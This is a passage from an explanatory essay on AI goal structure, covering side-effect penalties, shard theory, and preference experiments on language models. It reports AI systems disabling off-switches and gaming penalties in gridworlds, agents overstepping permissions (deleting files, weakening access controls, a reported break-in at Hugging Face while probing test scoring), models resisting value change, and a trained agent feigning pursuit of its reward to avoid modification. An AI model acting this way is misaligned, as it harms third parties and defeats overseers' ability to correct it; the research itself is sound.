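Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box stands between the agent and its goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can never move it out. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where it can still move it.

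To see how the penalty works, suppose there are 100 possible states, and that the corner puts 40 of them out of reach while the longer route loses only 5. If we ignore the number of steps and count the penalty once, d is 0.4 for the corner and 0.05 for the longer route. With β at 30, the penalties are 12 and 1.5. If the shortest route saves two moves worth a point each, taking it gains the agent 2 points but adds 10.5 to the penalty, so the agent takes the longer route.

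In the experiment, agents with no penalty pushed the box into the corner, and so did agents with the simple penalty for making the baseline unreachable. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route and performed almost perfectly.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the observation that damage usually interferes with many goals at once. Spilt paint, for example, is bad for every goal that requires a clean floor. The goals that damage interferes with probably include the one the designers should have written down. So an agent that preserves its ability to achieve many other goals may also preserve its ability to achieve the right one, even if nobody knows what that is.

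The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals. It doesn't pursue these, but it keeps track of how well it could. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Here ∅ means doing nothing, λ is the weight of the penalty, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is the total change in these amounts, divided by their sum if the agent did nothing.

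Each auxiliary goal in the experiments gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, with no information about what people wanted. Turner and colleagues used thirty of these goals, though five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. In five gridworlds, they compared the method with an ordinary learning agent and with an earlier version of relative reachability.

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
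|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The successful agent in the last column had a perfect model of its world and could look nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their other design choices.

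The choice of whether to penalise gains as well as losses explains the off-switch result. An agent that avoids being switched off can achieve more than one that is off, so a penalty that counts only losses doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch. The attainable utility penalty counts both. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

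The penalty's weight, λ, also has to be chosen carefully. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the game, after which the agent could get nothing for any auxiliary goal. This change in what it could get was as large as the total it was divided by, so the penalty was exactly λ and the agent's net reward was 1 − λ. The agent gained 0.33 by finishing when λ was 0.67, but it never finished when λ was above 1, because the penalty was then larger than the reward.

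### SafeLife and later work

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells, and it can disrupt a pattern just by approaching it. *SafeLife 1.0* described side effects as a large unsolved problem and said both penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

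In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. They rewarded agents for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but not for sparing the fragile green ones. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end differed from what they would have been without the agent.

It would have taken far too long to learn about thirty random goals in a world with billions of states, so they used only one. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues then compared this agent with one trained by PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty:

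| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

Agents with a cruder penalty for any change from the starting state sometimes did less damage, but they earned less reward, and on the last task they usually earned none. The attainable utility agent could push a crate aside for a small penalty because it could push the crate back.

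Some results were also unexplained. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of what had happened in a small gridworld. When the researchers raised the penalty's maximum weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

Newer research deals with AI agents built on language models, which can edit files and send messages. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable utility penalty to such agents. Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, and raises the penalty's weight after bad outcomes and lowers it after good ones.

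These agents can complete a task and still cause damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success" and gives examples such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls during a harmless task. It warns that users may not notice the damage because seeing the task finished reassures them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides 201 tasks for measuring changes that go beyond what the user authorised, such as when an agent sends a message without knowing which address the user meant. This test checks whether the agent had permission, whereas the SafeLife score measures how much it changed. An agent could do well on one test and badly on the other, because users may authorise large changes or forbid small ones.

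### Choosing the baseline

A penalty for changing the world has to say what the agent should compare the world with, and the obvious answers encourage strange behaviour.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so agents with either penalty removed the dish from the belt. A powerful agent with this baseline might try to stop people from growing old, building houses or changing their minds.

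One can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. In another gridworld, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline, and several versions of the penalty charged the agent for it at every step. The agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break. By the same logic, a medical AI might cure a patient and then make sure she died on schedule. (Versions that penalised only irreversible losses avoided this, because the agent could undo the rescue at any time.)

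A third baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced in their gridworld paper, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it later. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes a broken vase. The penalty therefore has to compare the predicted future after the action with the predicted future after inaction.

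Even then, inaction can be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The more things depend on an agent, the more often this happens. If an AI runs a city's water supply, doing nothing may leave everyone without water, so the AI won't be penalized for many lesser harms.

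This baseline also gives an agent no reason to help. If the neighbour's shed catches fire, a gardening robot incurs no penalty for letting it burn. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses in what the robot can do, the robot may even be penalised for putting the fire out, because it could do more with an intact shed than with a burnt one.

### Does a penalty bring the garden inside the goal?

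An agent with a well-designed penalty for side effects loses utility if it digs up the neighbour's garden, but loses nothing if a drought kills the garden. Its goal includes its own part in destroying the garden and still leaves out whether the garden survives. The penalty is enough to prevent much collateral damage, since the agent does that damage itself, but it doesn't make the agent look after anything.

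The penalty also doesn't reflect why the garden matters. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so it could penalize rearranging a heap of gravel as heavily as killing the roses if both put the same number of states out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about and learning the weights from human feedback. This would probably help, but it brings back the problem of putting human values into the goal, which the penalty was supposed to avoid.

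Another problem is that both penalties measure what the *agent* can still do, which is why the SafeLife agent could move crates freely. A superintelligence might be able to rebuild a smashed vase atom by atom, so breaking the vase would add little more to its penalty than moving a crate. It could also lock someone in a room and undo this ten years later by unlocking the door, but the person would still have lost those years. Whether the penalty registered that loss would depend on how much it reduced the agent's own options.

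### Training an agent to hold such a goal

All of this assumes that the penalty is in the agent's utility function. If designers instead put the penalty into a training reward, they get an agent that behaved well by that standard during training, but they can't be sure it wants to avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues evaluated the main SafeLife agents in the same environments they were trained in. In further runs, side effects tended to increase with the number of environments, though agents with the penalty still caused fewer than PPO. Turner and colleagues also point out that the penalty doesn't prevent damaging mistakes while an agent is still learning.

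*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a related failure in language-model agents. The researchers compared several ways of training agents on examples of what not to do, then tested the agents on new tasks in which it was unclear which contact the user meant. None of the agents learned to ask the user, which a careful assistant would have done. The researchers conclude, in line with earlier work on clarifying questions, that agents need positive examples of how to handle vague instructions.

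If designers managed to make a good penalty part of a wrapper-mind's fixed goal, the argument about Gandhi's pill would help people, because the agent would refuse to remove the penalty. But it would refuse just as firmly to change a bad baseline, so people could not persuade an agent that kept taking their sushi away to stop.

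## Trained AI systems with many learned aims

Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its behaviour on many tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the system slightly towards responses that would have scored better. Any aims the system ends up with come from these adjustments, not from a fixed goal that someone wrote into it. It could have many aims that are active only in some situations, and AI researchers disagree about whether further training would merge them into one.

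### The argument that training favours a single goal

One defender of the wrapper-mind idea argues that sufficiently varied training pushes an agent towards pursuing the scoring rule, or something close to it, at the expense of everything else.

The defender concedes that an agent often does well without any goal. A calculator adds correctly without one, and quick rules of thumb can work as well as deliberate planning in far less time. But the defender argues that each rule of thumb only approximates R and fails in some situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse often ran to the corner anyway. In more varied training mazes, "go to the corner" would have scored fewer points, and the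 defender expects that training would have replaced it with something closer to "find the cheese". The defender concludes that with enough variety, no fixed set of rules is good enough, and only an agent that works out what R requires in each new situation will always score well.

That explains why an agent would pursue R. To explain why it would pursue nothing else, the defender points to the harshest situations in training, where the agent has few resources or little chance of a good score. The agent can't tell in advance when these will come. An agent that liked to stop and look at flowers would lose points whenever time was short, so training would gradually remove the liking, and faster the more it distracted the agent. Training would also reward the agent for seizing any resources that might help with R later.

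The defender claims that any process that improves agents by small corrections pushes them toward becoming wrapper-minds with R as their goal, but doesn't claim that training completes the change. Training might stop partway, as evolution did with humans, or produce an agent whose goal is only a stand-in for R.

### What the critics replied

The main alternative is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. According to this theory, a trained mind has many values, called shards, each active only in certain contexts, and no single overarching goal. A woman might be ruthless at chess, patient with her children and thrifty in shops, without all three serving some further aim.

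Critics of the defender's argument objected that it confuses how an agent is organised with what it wants. Suppose training produced a wrapper-mind that wanted only to collect stamps. If it understood that a low score would lead to its being changed, it would pursue R for as long as it had to. Its scores would match those of an agent that really wanted R, so trainers couldn't tell the two apart by scores alone. The defender answered that the stamp collector would stop pursuing R only in situations unlike those in training, and that more varied training leaves fewer of them. But the number of possible situations is practically unlimited, and trainers would have to guess which ones a clever agent was waiting for.

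Critics also suspected that the argument was circular. If someone describes a thoroughly trained agent that doesn't pursue R, the defender can always reply that the training wasn't varied enough. The claim then amounts to saying that if you select hard enough for an agent that pursues R, you will get one. The defender tried to give the claim more content by describing an ideal case in which training covers every situation and the agent always gets a perfect score. On this view, real training approximates the ideal, and each new situation gives the agent more information about R. The critics saw no reason to treat this as the ideal that matters. Just as a student can know exactly what an examiner likes without liking it, an agent can learn everything about R as a fact about its trainers without ever adopting it as an aim.

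A set of shards can be stable under training too. The training algorithm changes an agent only where a change would improve its score. If an agent's shards already win every chess game and cross every room that training presents, the algorithm leaves them unchanged. So even if a wrapper-mind that pursued R would be stable, we can't infer from this which of the two designs training will reach.

The defender's best answer was that no agent can store a rule for every situation in a sufficiently varied world, so it must be able to invent new rules on the spot. Training would presumably aim this ability at R and let it override the older rules. The critics agreed that agents would need the ability but not that it would override the older rules. Shards could use it as a tool, the way a traveller lost in a strange town plans a route back to somewhere familiar and then carries on as before. They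 pointed out that evolution gave humans impressive planning abilities without aiming them at having as many descendants as possible. The defender replied that evolution kept shaping humans for most of their history, and that training would similarly keep shaping AI systems for some time after they learned to plan. This reply seems to help the critics more, because all that selection still didn't make people plan their lives around reproduction.

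By the end of the exchange, the defender accepted the modest claim that varied training is one pressure towards a single goal and that other pressures may work against it. This claim is mainly about whether training replaces a system's many aims with one, and it doesn't imply that the one aim would be simple. Developers score language models on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and much else, so an agent that pursued R perfectly would have a goal with many parts, but that goal would still leave out anything the scoring missed.

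### Humans as part-time wrapper-minds

The defender thinks humans have the machinery to be wrapper-minds, but doesn't think they are wrapper-minds. A person can apply the same general problem-solving ability to almost any goal, and each time she does, she reasons much as a wrapper-mind would. When she plans a journey, for instance, she holds the destination fixed and searches for the best way to get there.

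People can also choose to pursue a single goal for months or years, as far as their willpower allows, such as earning a first million dollars or preventing human extinction. But most people mostly switch between targets, and their values drift. The defender sees a trade-off, because single-minded people gather more resources for whatever they value, but people also value changing and being a little inconsistent, which they consider part of being human.

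If this is right, whether a mind is a wrapper-mind depends partly on the period considered. A woman racing to catch a train pushes past strangers and ignores a friend's greeting, but an hour later she buys the friend lunch. An AI system might likewise behave like a wrapper-mind during one task but have no goal that outlasts it.

### Settling goals by thinking about them

An agent could also make its own goals stable, without further training. If its aims keep changing, its efforts partly cancel out, like those of Alice and the werewolf. Both would rather have one lasting goal, though each would want it to be their own. Some writers on AI risk therefore expect unstable goals to become stable as agents get better at changing themselves. They assume that stable goals make an agent more effective. nostalgebraist doubted this and reported often finding the opposite when designing systems, because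 an unchecked optimiser goes to extremes.

Other researchers expect that any language model good enough to count as an AGI will routinely reason about its highest goals. One objection is that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. We can ask why we get thirsty and wish we didn't, but we can't decide to stop getting thirsty. Developers have used an enormous amount of computing power to train language models to follow instructions, and perhaps that aim is as hard for a model to change as thirst is for us.

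Hunger strikers still feel hungry, but they have adopted a goal that governs what they do, and some have died for it. A language-model agent might similarly treat a coding task as its main goal for a while, then conclude that it had misunderstood what its main goal was. Reflection could therefore settle an agent's aims or overturn aims that had seemed settled. The outcome probably depends on how the agent interprets what training has already put into it.

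### Fitting one utility function to a model's choices

Researchers can more easily test whether a language model's many preferences fit together. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models (18 with open weights and 5 proprietary) pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question several times in each order.

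They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If parrots have an average of 2, kayaks have an average of 1, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

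The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose by tossing a fair coin, its preferences among any three outcomes would be circular 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

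Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as an expected utility maximiser would, and they valued some states as means to others. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios in which, for example, one starting point led to a good ending 70% of the time and another only 20%. As models got larger, their utilities for the starting points more closely matched those implied by the endings and their probabilities. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, the match disappeared.

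In these results, the models had preferences about hundreds of different things, including parrots and property law, but a single ranking predicted most of their choices among them. An agent with a multi-part utility function would choose in roughly the same way, though the results don't show that the ranking directs everything a model does.

There is less evidence about whether the aims are fixed. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and asked how it ranked those futures. The larger the model, the lower it ranked futures in which it had lost a strong preference, which recalls Gandhi and the pill. But the researchers stress that this doesn't show that current models resist being changed. Developers can still alter a model's values, however it ranks such changes. Mazeika and colleagues trained one model to match the preferences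 of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, including in situations that the training hadn't covered.

To find out how far models pursue what they rank highly, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is far more often than chance, but a hard optimiser would have done so more consistently, since naming the favourite painting took no effort.

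### Valuing lives by nationality

The most widely discussed finding in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to a model's utility for saving N lives there. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, then one Japanese life is worth as much to the model as ten American ones, because ln 10 is about 2.3. That was roughly the exchange rate they found for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which might well have denied any such preference if asked directly. By the same method, it also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

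*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the suspicion that the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. The study presented GPT-4o with every pair of countries, in both directions. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, a hierarchy of nationalities appeared again. On a five-point scale that allowed "neutral", the model valued lives equally regardless of nationality.

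This is a serious objection to the claim about lives. Someone who is indifferent between two identical jars of jam may still take the left one whenever she has to choose, and a researcher who recorded only her choices would wrongly conclude that she prefers it. The neutral answers could also reflect a gap in the model's preferences, or training to avoid offence. But the experiment doesn't address the other comparisons among the 500 outcomes, where models may have real preferences. And a model in charge of an ambulance service with one ambulance would have to choose, so even a bias that appears only in forced choices could do harm.

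### Choosing work and doing it

In *Utility Engineering*, the models' answers had no consequences for them, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten companies do whatever task they picked. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. In a second, it chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third, which of two pieces of professional work to begin.

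The models picked the short version more often when the job was tedious, and more capable models showed this tendency more strongly. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 points below comparable ones on Wang and colleagues' rating scale, which is similar to the one for chess players, so the models would choose the comparable question about 86% of the time. The models also liked explaining concepts, disliked making ethical judgements and recommending products, and preferred technical work to real estate.

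Their favourite questions were of a stranger kind. The researchers had let models write about whatever they liked, then worked backwards to questions that would produce similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every kind that people had asked. (Some of this may be a matter of style. The models also preferred well-written questions, and an AI had helped to write the leisure ones.)

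Circular preferences again became rarer as models became more capable, which supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding with real tasks instead of imaginary outcomes. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences are hard to trace to training, since developers reward models for doing tedious work and have no obvious reason to make them dislike real estate. If so, models have learned a number of small aims that nobody chose. The experiments don't show much about how hard models pursue these aims. Models could always choose either option without giving up anything else, so a "strong" preference means a consistent one, and a model might give up very little to satisfy it.

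Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested that more directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and government policies. These utilities correctly predicted about 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund something if the model's entry won, such as saving the lives of a particular species. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others near the bottom. Three other models compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

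A model that cared about these outcomes should have done better work for the ones it preferred. It didn't:

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, rather than a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to try hard, rather than not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause, rather than nothing | 40.5% |

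The first figure is indistinguishable from an even split. The other figures show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Across the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, urging the model to try hard clearly improved the work in 25, while promising it a preferred outcome clearly improved it in none.

The prospect of helping a harmful cause made the models' work worse, so they weren't ignoring the promised consequences altogether. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but it seems likelier that a ranking can predict a model's choices without giving it a reason to make an effort. The paperclip maximiser's utility function both predicts its choices and motivates its effort. In these seven models, the ranking predicted choices but didn't seem to motivate effort, so evidence that a model's preferences fit one utility function is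 a poor guide to how hard it will optimise for them.

### Losing track of several targets

An agent with several satiable aims should stop working on each aim once it has met it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could do this over a long series of decisions. They ran each task ten times on each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the current numbers and a separate score for each aim, but no total score.

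In the simplest task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target despite random changes. It scored a point for each unit it added, but lost ten points for each unit of distance from the target whenever the quantity strayed too far. Both models mostly managed this. With two independent quantities to control, they often began well and then went wrong. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept quantity A close to its target throughout, but from about the thirtieth step it added more and more to quantity B, first 15 units at a time, then 20, then 25. By the end, B was nearly 11,000 units above its target of 100. On the second-to-last step, the model gained 325 points for adding 325 units and lost about 110,000 points for being so far above the target.

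In another task, the model had ten units to divide at each step between two aims with diminishing returns, and was penalised for letting them get out of balance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided the units fairly evenly, then gave all ten to the first aim on every step from the eleventh onwards. By the last step, those ten units earned about 0.9 points. They would have earned about 6.3 if given to the neglected aim, and would also have reduced a penalty that had grown to about 460 points a step. An explicit hint about balance in the instructions helped, but the failures still occurred.

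The models in these runs weren't maximising their scores, and nobody had given them a reason to increase B, although from outside they looked like paperclip maximisers. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations without claiming to know which is right. A model may imitate its own recent actions, so that a few increases in a row lead to more. It may default to treating more as better. Or training may have taught it to combine its aims in a weighted sum, which can favour giving everything to one of them, as with the 90 units.

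In the experiment, a model that could pursue two aims at step 5 was sometimes pursuing only one by step 50, though its instructions hadn't changed. So a system with several aims can do the damage that people expect from a single-minded maximiser because its aims are unstable. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe patterns but don't report how often each occurred, so we can't tell from the experiment how common the failure is. It also tested only two small models, which are a poor guide to current ones.

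### Consistent and scattered errors

If a powerful system does something its developers didn't want, it might be pursuing the wrong goal, or it might just be making a mess of things. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common by giving models the same problem many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

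Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how far its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that outputs 13 every time has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its average squared error is 9. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but it has no bias and a variance of 9. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

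Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about how an AI should behave. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder problems take longer, so difficulty alone might have explained this. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same problem, and the longer attempts were again more incoherent, though about as accurate.

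Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they tended to be more scattered, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got bigger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

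Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause trouble through something like industrial accidents more often than through steady pursuit of a bad goal. They add that systems that behave as optimisers of a fixed goal have "measure zero" among all possible systems. Charlie Steiner's objection to nostalgebraist's use of the same phrase applies here too, because training may heavily favour such systems.

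The researchers state a more important limit of their experiments. All the tasks had right answers, and they believe that training had rewarded models for more or less the right thing. They worry that if the reward is wrong, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more reliably. The recommender system that maximised revenue and engagement is an extreme case of such bias, because it had no variance.

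Scattered results also don't show that an agent lacks a fixed goal. A chess player who always wants to win but blunders at random has high variance. The measure captures how reliably a system reaches the same result, which depends on its skill as well as its aims. It is most relevant to how effectively a system can pursue any goal over a long series of steps. All the models date from 2025, and their successors can work on much longer tasks, so the amount of scatter may have changed considerably. The researchers found that averaging a model's answers over several attempts cut the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is seldom possible for actions in the world, though, because one usually can't undo the first attempt before making the second.

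The runaway models in *BioBlue* are compatible with this picture, even though Pihlakas and Kuriakose stress that the failures were not random. The two papers look at different things, and a system can pursue one thing relentlessly within a run and still be unpredictable from one run to the next. In three of the runs they describe, GPT-4o mini began to overshoot at steps 8, 42 and 67, and it finished 10,978, 227 and 131 units above the target. Each run looks single-minded, but variance makes up about 64% of the squared error across the three. These runs are examples of failure, not a fair sample.

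In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. As far as anyone can tell, their aims had nothing to do with Hugging Face itself, so the break-in is a real case of damage to a third party in the course of a task. It doesn't show that the agents had a fixed goal, because an agent that takes up a new aim with every task could have behaved the same way until the test ended.
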